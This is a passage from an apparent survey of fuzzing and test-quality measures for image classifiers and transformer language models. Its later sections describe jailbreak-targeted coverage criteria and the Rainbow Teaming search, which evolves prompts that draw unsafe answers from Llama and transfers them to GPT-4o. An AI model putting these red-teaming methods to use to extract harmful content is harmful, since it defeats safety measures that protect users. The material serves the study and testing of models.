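They tried over 500 settings for each network and chose among them using visual checks and two scores for how compact and well separated the clusters were.

| Dataset and network | Misclassified images | Clusters | Images per cluster |
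|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 9,270 | 85 | 109 |
| MNIST, LeNet-1 | 11,296 | 137 | 82 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-4 | 6,793 | 141 | 48 |
| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 3,160 | 147 | 21 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 3,575 | 177 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, 12-layer network | 2,880 | 187 | 15 |

The last column is a simple division that does not account for noise. The network with the fewest failures had the most clusters, so ranking networks by number of failures can give a completely different order from ranking them by estimated faults.

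To check whether a cluster represented one fault, the researchers retrained the two CIFAR-10 networks on the original training data plus 85% of the images in one cluster. They tested each network on the remaining 15% and on the other clusters, and repeated this for each network's ten largest clusters. The original networks had misclassified all these images. After retraining, the 12-layer network averaged 67% accuracy on the held-out images from the same cluster and 28% on the other clusters, while ResNet-20 averaged 69% and 30%.

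This is good evidence that images in a cluster have something in common, but weaker evidence that each cluster is a separate fault. The clustering used the correct label as a feature, so retraining on a cluster also makes the network more likely to predict that label. A useful control would be to test the retrained network on failures from a different cluster with the same pair of labels. If it did equally well on those, counting clusters would add little to counting label pairs.

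Aghababaeyan and colleagues also tested whether more varied sets of images reveal more faults. Their main measure was geometric diversity, the squared volume that the images' feature vectors span:

*G* = det(*VV*ᵀ)

Each row of *V* is one image's feature vector. With two features, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a score of 1, while the similar vectors (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) give 0.01. The score is zero if the set contains a duplicate image or has more images than features. Run A's 1,000 failures would therefore score zero with 512 features.

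The researchers drew 60 random sets of images at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000, for all six networks. They then calculated the correlation between each measure and the number of fault clusters in a set. The table shows how many of the 30 correlations were positive and statistically significant.

| Measure | Significant positive correlations |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation of the features | 10 |
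| *k*-multisection coverage | 5 |
| Top-*k* neuron coverage | 4 |
| Likelihood surprise | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong-activation coverage | 2 |
| Distance surprise | 0 |

Of the 210 results for the seven coverage criteria, 18 were significant, compared with about five expected by chance. Geometric diversity was far more consistent, but its correlations were modest, between 0.25 and 0.39 on the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks and the 12-layer CIFAR-10 network.

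Part of the diversity score's advantage could come from the method, because the score and the clusters both depend on VGG-16 features. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested for this by clustering the whole test set, including images the network got right. Sets that covered more of those general clusters did not contain significantly more fault clusters, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The networks were also weak. LeNet-5 had only 87.85% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 98.98% for the same architecture in the FuzzInsight experiment. None of the images came from a fuzzer, so it is unknown whether the clusters would separate faults equally well among thousands of blurred or foggy mutants.

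*CAFD* (2026) uses the same clustering to estimate faults. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) repeats the retraining check on three randomly chosen clusters, again with better results inside the cluster than outside it. The second paper also shows that the clustering depends heavily on its settings. On AndroZoo, a collection of Android apps, the best score for cluster separation was 0.83 with UMAP but 0.06 with principal component analysis, a simpler way to compress the features.

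Planting known faults would be closer to the check Klees and colleagues made. *TopoMap* (2025) describes such a test, which looks for clusters of images that can distinguish deliberately faulty networks from the original.

### Whether people agree that a failure is real

All these measures rest on the assumption that the network was wrong. Riccio and Tonella (2022) ran the largest human check of that assumption in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*. They collected misclassified images from five test generators and had 220 people on a crowdsourcing site label them. An image was valid if people could assign it to one of the task's classes. Two people saw each image, and the researchers discarded it if the two people disagreed about its validity.

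DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels. SINVAD and Feature Perturbations use generative networks, which build images from a short list of numbers. DeepJanus edits the outline of a digit. The table gives the share of images that people judged invalid, and then the share of valid images that kept their original label.

| Generator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 19%, 92% | 23%, 79% | 10%, 94% |
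| DLFuzz | 0%, 99% | 4%, 50% | 0%, 95% |
| SINVAD | 0%, 58% | 10%, 9% | 40%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 1%, 54% | 19%, 46% | 0%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | 0%, 93% | 39%, 9% | Not tested |

On average, people judged 4% of the MNIST images, 19% of the SVHN house-number images and 12.5% of the ImageNet images invalid. Changed labels were a bigger problem. SINVAD's SVHN images usually looked like real digits, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed the original digit. Multiplying that 9% by the share of images that were valid suggests that only about 8% of SINVAD's SVHN failures were real mistakes by the network.

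DLFuzz's developers found that none of 366 failures on handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs had changed the image's meaning. Riccio and Tonella's results mostly agree for those datasets, but in their study only half of DLFuzz's valid house-number images kept their label. Small, blurry house numbers may be hard to read even before fuzzing, and the study gives no figures for unaltered images that would show how many labels changed because of fuzzing.

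The exact percentages are also uncertain because all the MNIST and SVHN images started as a 5, all the ImageNet images started as a pizza, and each generator had only 20 ImageNet images. On SVHN, the two assessors disagreed on 24% to 32% of the images, depending on the generator, and discarding these probably made the rest look clearer than a typical failure. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) avoids this loss by counting "unsure" answers as a separate measure of ambiguity.

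### How invalid images inflate variety

Invalid images can distort measured variety more than the failure count. Suppose a campaign finds 100 real failures, 50 in each of two class pairs, and also produces 20 images of static. If those 20 images fall into 20 other class pairs, the failure count rises by 20%, but the number of pairs rises from 2 to 22. Entropy rises from 1 bit to 2.20 bits, equivalent to going from 2 equally common kinds of failure to 4.6.

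Static also tends to lie far from real images in feature space, so it raises distance scores. Clustering can discard a few scattered examples as noise, but hundreds of nearly white images could form a cluster and count as a fault. Images with changed labels are harder to notice. They can add class pairs that the network never confused, and they inflate seed utilisation.

The same problem affects coverage. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, 2021) found that three test-generation techniques produced many invalid images, which falsely raised coverage scores. A fuzzer that searches for unusual activations may therefore select for images that a person would reject, unless it restricts mutations, as DeepHunter does by limiting how much an image can change.

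### Automatic checks

Riccio and Tonella tested two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both train a network to compress and reconstruct the training images. When the network reconstructs a new image badly, the validator rejects the image as unlike the training data. On average, the validators agreed with human judgments 78% of the time.

The validators made serious errors in both directions that the average does not show. On DeepXplore's MNIST images, DAIV was right only 11% of the time, mostly because it rejected readable digits whose backgrounds were not fully black. On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, including those that people considered meaningless, so their 87% accuracy there was the share of images that were valid. Neither validator checks whether an image still matches its label, so both accepted all of SINVAD's house numbers even though most had become different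 digits.

*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) combines 13 image measurements with active learning, in which a program selects the examples it should learn most from and people label them. This may correct some of the errors from relying on reconstruction alone, but it still requires some human work.

*VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) checks the label as well. It tests models that answer questions about images or match images with text, and it uses another such model as a judge. The judge receives the original input with its correct answer and assesses whether the mutated input should have the same answer. It receives the tested model's output only in a separate call, where it checks whether that output is wrong.

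| Judge's verdict on the suspected failures | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed failure | 121,235 | 81.7% |
| The mutation changed the correct answer | 21,961 | 14.8% |
| Invalid input, or no decision | 3,065 | 2.1% |
| The model's answer was also correct | 2,053 | 1.4% |

Nine graduate students who were not authors checked samples of the confirmed failures and agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of them. An ordinary metamorphic oracle would have counted all 148,314 cases as failures. The judge confirmed a smaller share when mutations affected both the image and the text (75.0% to 83.0%) than when they affected only the image (86.3% to 91.6%). Two changes that are harmless separately can alter the correct answer together, so checking each mutation on its own isn't enough.

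This is the most promising automatic check because it covers both validity and labels at scale. But even after this check, 5% to 11% of the sampled failures were false, and a rare kind of failure could easily be one of the false ones.

### The cost of triage

Triage means sorting the failures, removing the false ones and finding out what the rest have in common. Published campaign times usually exclude this work. Duan and colleagues, for example, do not count calls to the judge towards their test budget. At two calls per suspected failure, this one method would require about 297,000 calls to the judge.

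Human checking can take longer than fuzzing. A campaign of 15,000 iterations can produce about 14,000 failures. If a person needs five seconds for each image, checking them all takes over 19 hours, or 39 person-hours if two people check each image. Vekariya and colleagues' fastest CIFAR-100 campaign took just over two hours, and their neuron-coverage campaign took 40 hours. If each produced 14,000 failures and one person checked them, fuzzing and checking together would take about 22 and 60 hours. The slower campaign would then take less than three times as long as the faster one, instead of 19 times.

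Invalid images also waste the time spent generating them. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) measures how many seeds a generator uses for each failure that people accept as valid. When the generator had no limit on how unusual its MNIST images could be, people accepted 11 out of 25, and each accepted failure took 42 seeds. A moderate limit raised the acceptance rate to 80%. Adjusting the limit for each seed produced 15 accepted failures from 161 seeds, or about 11 seeds per failure. The rates are rough because there were only two assessors and 25 images, but the reduction in seeds is large.

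A tester who only wants to know what share of the failures is false can check a random sample. About 385 images are enough to estimate the share to within five percentage points, and one person can check them in around half an hour at five seconds per image. But sampling leaves the unchecked false failures in the set, and retraining on them could teach a network wrong labels.

Clustering failures could reduce the work of finding their causes. Riccio and Tonella cite a study by Attaoui and colleagues in which people identified the common cause of a group of failures as well from five images as from 10 to 15. If a person inspected five images from each of the 187 clusters on the 12-layer CIFAR-10 network, they would look at 935 images instead of 2,880. The reduction would be much larger for a fuzzing campaign that produced thousands of near-copies, as long as the clustering program did not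 discard the rare failures as noise.

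## Experiments on transformer language models

Most of the experiments so far used image classifiers. A fuzzer can run the same loop on a language model, but nearly every step is harder or slower.

A fuzzer has to edit text by replacing, adding or removing whole words or characters, because a word can't be changed slightly in the way a pixel can be made one level brighter. Even a simple edit can change the right answer. Ren and colleagues avoid swapping the order of words because "I saw a man with a telescope" would become "I saw a telescope with a man". Replacing words with synonyms is safer, but if each word of a 20-word question has five acceptable synonyms, there are still 6²⁰ versions of the question, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵.

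Each test can also take much longer. A classifier labels a text in one forward pass, but a model that writes its answer needs a pass for every token, so a 300-token answer takes about 300 passes in sequence. Many models also choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt may fail in one run and not in another. If a prompt fails 30% of the time, the chance of missing the failure is 70% with one run and still 24% with four.

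A written answer rarely has a single correct wording, so the fuzzer often can't compare it with a stored label. Many companies also offer their models only through a service that returns text, so outside testers can't see the activations they need to calculate coverage.

### Coverage from failures and from harmless changes

Ren and colleagues tested six open models, ranging from ALBERT, with 12 million parameters, to a LLaMA model with 7 billion. They used four classification tasks: sorting news, judging sentiment, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They also tested translation and summarisation.

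For the classification tasks, the researchers started with 5,000 texts that the model labelled correctly, then made two more sets of the same size. One contained failures produced with three published attacks. The other contained texts with similar changes to words or characters that did not change the model's answer. The table shows how many percentage points each set added to the coverage of the original texts, with the harmless changes first and the failures second. Decoder-only models, such as LLaMA, generate text one token at a time. Encoder-only models, such as BERT, read the whole text at once, and T5 combines both designs.

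| Criterion | Decoder-only | Encoder-only | Encoder-decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9, 4.1 | 2.4, 2.6 | 2.8, 3.0 |
| *k*-multisection, *k* = 100 | 3.8, 4.2 | 2.8, 2.9 | 4.2, 4.4 |
| Boundary | 21.6, 22.1 | 19.3, 19.8 | 20.8, 19.9 |
| Strong activation | 21.8, 22.6 | 19.4, 20.1 | 20.6, 20.9 |
| Causality-aware | 0.1, 0.6 | 0.7, 1.0 | 0.5, 0.6 |

The failures added barely more coverage than the harmless changes did. The paper's abstract gives the average difference as 0.32%, its results section gives 0.28%, and averaging the published table gives 0.23 percentage points. Whichever figure is right, nearly all the extra coverage came from adding new texts. The difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 26 comparisons where coverage still had room to rise, so it is probably real for several criteria. However, it is too small to help a tester recognise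 failures.

A fuzzer would use coverage to predict which harmless mutants will lead to a failure if mutated further, but this experiment did not follow any mutant that far.

The large gains in boundary and strong-activation coverage may result simply from testing more texts. Both criteria depend on each neuron's range over the training data. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, argue that measuring those ranges over a large language model's full training set is intractable, so a tester has to use a sample. Suppose the sample and the test set each contain 5,000 texts of a similar kind. Each neuron's highest value over all 10,000 texts is then equally likely to come from either set, so the test set should exceed the sample's maximum in about 50% of the neurons. Adding another 5,000 texts to the test set should raise that to about 67%. Strong-activation coverage on BERT, T5 and LLaMA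 was close to these predictions, at 45% to 50% for the original texts and 62% to 70% with the failures added.

Other criteria had little room to rise, as the original 5,000 texts show.

| Criterion | BERT | T5 | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.25 | 100% | 99.1% | 96.6% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | 99.9% | 97.0% | 60.3% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 83.0% | 70.1% | 37.1% |
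| *k*-multisection, *k* = 10 | 99.6% | 98.7% | 98.9% |
| *k*-multisection, *k* = 100 | 93.0% | 87.3% | 87.5% |

The standard 110-million-parameter BERT has about 64,500 neurons by Ren and colleagues' definition. At a threshold of 0.5, those texts leave only about 65 neurons uncovered, so a fuzzer that had already run the texts could keep at most about 65 mutants.

### Coverage as a measure of variety

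The older criteria did better at measuring the variety of a test set. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with 5,000 lightly altered copies of a few texts, and with a larger set of such copies. They expected the originals to score highest and the smaller set of copies lowest. The scores followed this order in 26 of 33 classification cases and 18 of 22 generation cases. This adds up to 44 of 55, although the paper gives the total as 56. NLC and its order-dependent version accounted for six of the 11 exceptions, and saturation explains several of the others.

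On LLaMA, for example, boundary coverage was 45.0% for the original texts, 36.2% for the larger set of copies and 26.3% for the smaller set. Yuan and colleagues had found the reverse on images, where noisy copies of 100 photographs scored higher than 10,000 different photographs. One possible reason for the difference is that Ren and colleagues average each neuron's value over the whole text. Changing one of 40 tokens directly alters only one of the 40 averaged values, although attention spreads some of the effect to other tokens.

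Coverage also rose in 30 of 33 cases when the classes were more balanced. With a threshold of 0.75, BERT's neuron coverage was 59.0% for 2,500 texts from one class, 67.5% for 5,000 texts from the same class and 83.0% for 5,000 texts split between two classes. This is a useful check on the criterion, but it helps a fuzzer little, because the seeds already have labels and the fuzzer can count the classes directly.

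### A fuzzing experiment with three cheap criteria

Ren and colleagues then used coverage to guide fuzzing. Each campaign started from 1,000 texts and produced 10,000 mutants by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words. To limit computation, they used only neuron coverage, boundary coverage and strong-activation coverage. In the combined campaign, the fuzzer kept a mutant if it raised any of the three.

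For translation and summarisation, the experiments measured how much the mutations lowered BLEU, a score for the overlap in wording between an output and a reference text.

| Guide | Failures, classification | Seconds | Drop in BLEU, generation | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | Not reported | 7.11% | Not reported |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 | 7.56% | 2,146 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 | 7.94% | 2,990 |
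| Strong-activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 | 7.61% | 3,842 |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 | 10.65% | 7,702 |

The combination raised the failure rate from 15.89% to 20.45%, finding 29% more failures than random mutation. The 4.56% gain in the abstract is the difference in percentage points. The introduction gives 3.35%, which matches none of the results and is probably left over from an earlier draft. Neuron coverage alone found only 15 more failures than random mutation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

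The missing baseline times make it hard to judge whether guidance was worthwhile. If the times cover whole campaigns, the random campaign should have taken no more than about 97 seconds, because it does the same work as the neuron-coverage campaign without the coverage calculation. It could have tested over 27,000 mutants in 265 seconds and, at the same rate, found more than 4,300 failures, about twice as many as the combination found. If the times cover only the extra work, the combination finds failures faster only if the random campaign takes more than about 15 minutes.

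The baseline also mutated only the starting texts, while the guided fuzzer could mutate texts it had already changed. Several small changes in a row are more likely than one to cause a wrong answer, but they are also more likely to change which answer is correct. This could also explain the ranking, because a nearly saturated criterion such as neuron coverage keeps few mutants, while a fuzzer that accepts a gain on any of three criteria keeps more and builds longer chains of changes. The experiment therefore can't separate the value of coverage from the value of keeping mutants at all. It also counted failures without sorting them by kind, so it is unknown whether the extra 456 include any new kinds.

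### Criteria designed for language models

*LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) includes the control that Ren and colleagues' experiment lacks. Its random fuzzer decides by chance whether to keep a mutant and leaves the rest of the loop unchanged.

They also designed nine criteria around the way language models generate text. Four reduce each attention output to its mean, variance or one of two measures of shape, then divide the range of those values into sections. Two track how uncertain the model is about the next token. The other three follow neurons from one token to the next. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.2, 0.1, 2.4 and 0.3 over four tokens, and the threshold is 1. Ren and colleagues' method would not count the neuron as covered, because its average output is 0.75. "Instant hyperactive" coverage does count it, because its output exceeded the threshold once. A stricter version requires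 the output to exceed the threshold more than a set number of times.

Looking at every token makes saturation worse. If a neuron has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold on any one token, it has a 95% chance of doing so at least once in a 300-token answer. After 1,000 tests on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model, instant coverage reached 99.56%.

This criterion nevertheless gave some of the best fuzzing results. On one set of factual questions, 86% of the tests it guided produced a wrong answer, compared with 60% when the fuzzer kept mutants at random and 70% for the better of two attacks based on genetic algorithms. Averaged over four datasets, the success rate on this model was 76% for the new criteria and 57% for the three baselines. The gap was smaller on a second model, Vicuna, at 49% to 43%.

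These results are better evidence for guidance than Ren and colleagues' experiment, but the fuzzer's mutations included randomly deleting, inserting and swapping words, which can turn a question into a different one or into nonsense. The published procedure also has no step for removing questions that the model answered wrongly before any mutation, so part of each success rate may be the model's ordinary error rate. Xie, Song and colleagues limited the number of tests rather than the time, so it is unclear whether guidance would keep its advantage if the time spent reading activations at every token were counted.

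Wei and colleagues reduce that cost by ignoring most of the activations. They are interested in jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce harmful content it should refuse. They run a small calibration set of harmful prompts through the model, take the vector *h* from one layer for each, and find the few directions in which these vectors vary most. The score of a new prompt *x* on direction *v*ⱼ is

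*f*ⱼ(*x*) = *v*ⱼ · (*h*(*x*) − μ)

where μ is the average vector of the calibration set. Six coverage criteria then measure how much of these directions, and of their combinations, a set of prompts has reached. Ten directions in a layer of 4,096 numbers would take up only 164 kB.

Wei and colleagues report that their criteria give credit for effective jailbreaks but little for harmless or repetitive prompts, unlike criteria based on all the neurons. They used the criteria to rank tests and select attack prompts, which is close to what a fuzzer needs, but a timed campaign would be a stronger test of the method. The method also depends on the calibration set, so a prompt that exposes an unfamiliar type of harm might produce little signal along directions taken from familiar types.

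Another option is to count the features that inputs activate in a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers (the features), only a few of which are active at a time. *Less is Enough* (2026) uses the features that a dataset has not yet activated to decide what new training data to generate. This count can saturate too. In *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025), ordinary prompts activated over 99% of the features in several autoencoders trained on a model's first layer, though fewer in those trained on deeper layers. Neither paper tests using these features to guide fuzzing.

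### Filling a grid of prompt types

A fuzzer can also aim for variety without reading any activations. The tester defines the types of prompt to cover and arranges them in a grid, then the fuzzer searches for the best prompt in each cell. This method, MAP-Elites, comes from evolutionary computing.

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, applied it to prompts that lead to unsafe answers. Their grid has ten categories of risk and ten styles of prompt, so 100 cells. Each new prompt goes through these steps:

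1. The program picks a stored prompt at random and a cell to fill, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell, once for the risk category and once for the style.
3. The program discards the result if it is too similar to its parent.
4. The model under test answers the prompt.
5. A judging model compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell. The prompt with the more unsafe answer stays.

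The choice of cell directs effort to neglected areas, as seed rules do in an image fuzzer. After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the 100 stored prompts succeeded against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% against two other open models.

Most of the computation goes into running the helper models. Each candidate that passes the filter requires two calls to the rewriting model, one to the target model and at least two to the judge, which receives the answers in both orders. The helpers had 70 billion parameters and the main target had 7 billion. If every call handled the same amount of text, the target would account for about 2% of the computation. At one candidate per iteration, a search would make 4,000 calls to the rewriting model, about 1,500 to the target and at least 3,000 to the judge. Samvelyan and colleagues processed candidates in batches of 16 to 64. If they counted each batch as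 one iteration, these totals would be 16 to 64 times larger.

A coverage signal that takes as long to compute as another run of the 7-billion-parameter target would double the time of a test that needs no helpers. In this search it would add about 2%, so even a small improvement in guidance could be worthwhile.

Nearly identical prompts can occupy different cells, so a full grid does not guarantee varied failures. Samvelyan and colleagues tested this by removing their similarity filter. The success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts became much less varied. Their self-BLEU, which measures how much wording they share, rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

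A method can also fill many cells, and so look thorough, while doing only slightly better than a simpler method. In a search for trivia questions that a model answers wrongly, building on earlier questions filled 97% of the grid, but writing every question from scratch filled 90%. The difference was larger in *Diverse Prompts* (2025), which looked for prompts that help models do ordinary tasks. Its grid search filled over 60% of the cells with good prompts in 21 of 28 runs, compared with six for random search. On one logic task, however, only prompts without worked examples did well, and good prompts filled only 20% of the cells, so some cells may have no good entry to find.

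The search also cannot discover a category that the tester left out. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a grid of five types of edit at five strengths to test models that score mathematical reasoning, and it warns that such a grid does not cover the space of possible texts.

Samvelyan and colleagues also retrained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on prompts from 12 grids. On prompts from three other grids, the success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the search again on the retrained model, the success rate reached 39%. Testing only on stored failures would have missed most of the remaining weakness. Experiments that retrain image classifiers and then test them only on stored failures could miss weaknesses in the same way.

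### Language models as judges

Both the grid search and LeCov's fuzzer use a language model as the oracle. Samvelyan and colleagues compared language-model judges with people on 100 pairs of prompts and answers. Two people agreed 83% of the time on whether an answer was unsafe. People agreed with GPT-4 81% of the time and with Llama Guard, a model trained to detect unsafe text, 78% of the time. The judges agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with one another, but they still disagreed with people on about one answer in five.

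Such disagreement can greatly change a failure count. In another test, Samvelyan and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts covering 100 specific harmful requests. Llama Guard counted 66 successes, while the benchmark's own classifier counted eight. On prompts about cyberattacks, an automatic evaluation rated every one a success, while human experts rated between 80% and 94% as successes.

False alarms matter more when real failures are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are real failures, and a judge detects 90 of them but also flags 5% of the good answers. It will flag 585 answers, and 495 of those (85%) will be false alarms. A guided search can make this worse because it keeps whatever the judge rates highest, including false alarms. Samvelyan and colleagues reduce the risk by having the judge compare two answers instead of scoring one, and by using different models for the final count.

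### From 7 billion parameters to the largest models

Ren and colleagues conclude that the criteria work about equally well from 110 million to 7 billion parameters. In the test of variety, coverage ranked the sets as expected in eight of 11 cases on BERT and nine of 11 on both T5 and LLaMA. But these three models also differ in design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. A better test would use several sizes of one model. Samvelyan and colleagues did this for their grid search, which succeeded at least 90% of the time on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

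Memory requirements are easier to predict. A model with 128 blocks, layers 16,384 wide and inner layers 65,536 wide would have about 400 billion parameters. Neuron coverage would need less than 2 MB for its flags, but NLC would need about 2.6 TB for its covariances. That is over three times the memory needed for the model itself at two bytes per parameter. Ren and colleagues suggest that testers of very large models look for a small, representative part of the activations to measure.

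The signals' usefulness on the largest models of 2026 is much less certain. Ren and colleagues tested models from 2018 to 2023 and cut most inputs off at 128 tokens. In their classification experiment, nearly 16% of random mutants caused a failure. If a stronger model failed on only one mutant in 10,000, a campaign of the same length would find about one failure, too few to compare criteria. Guidance might matter more for such a model, because random testing would find so little, but these experiments can't show whether coverage would provide that guidance.

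An outside tester of a closed model can use a grid search or try failures found on an open model. Samvelyan and colleagues ran prompts from four small open models on OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o, with four attempts per prompt. Between 12% and 66% succeeded, depending on which open model they came from. A tester could therefore use activations to fuzz an open model and then try the failures on a closed one, but this would find only the weaknesses the two models share.
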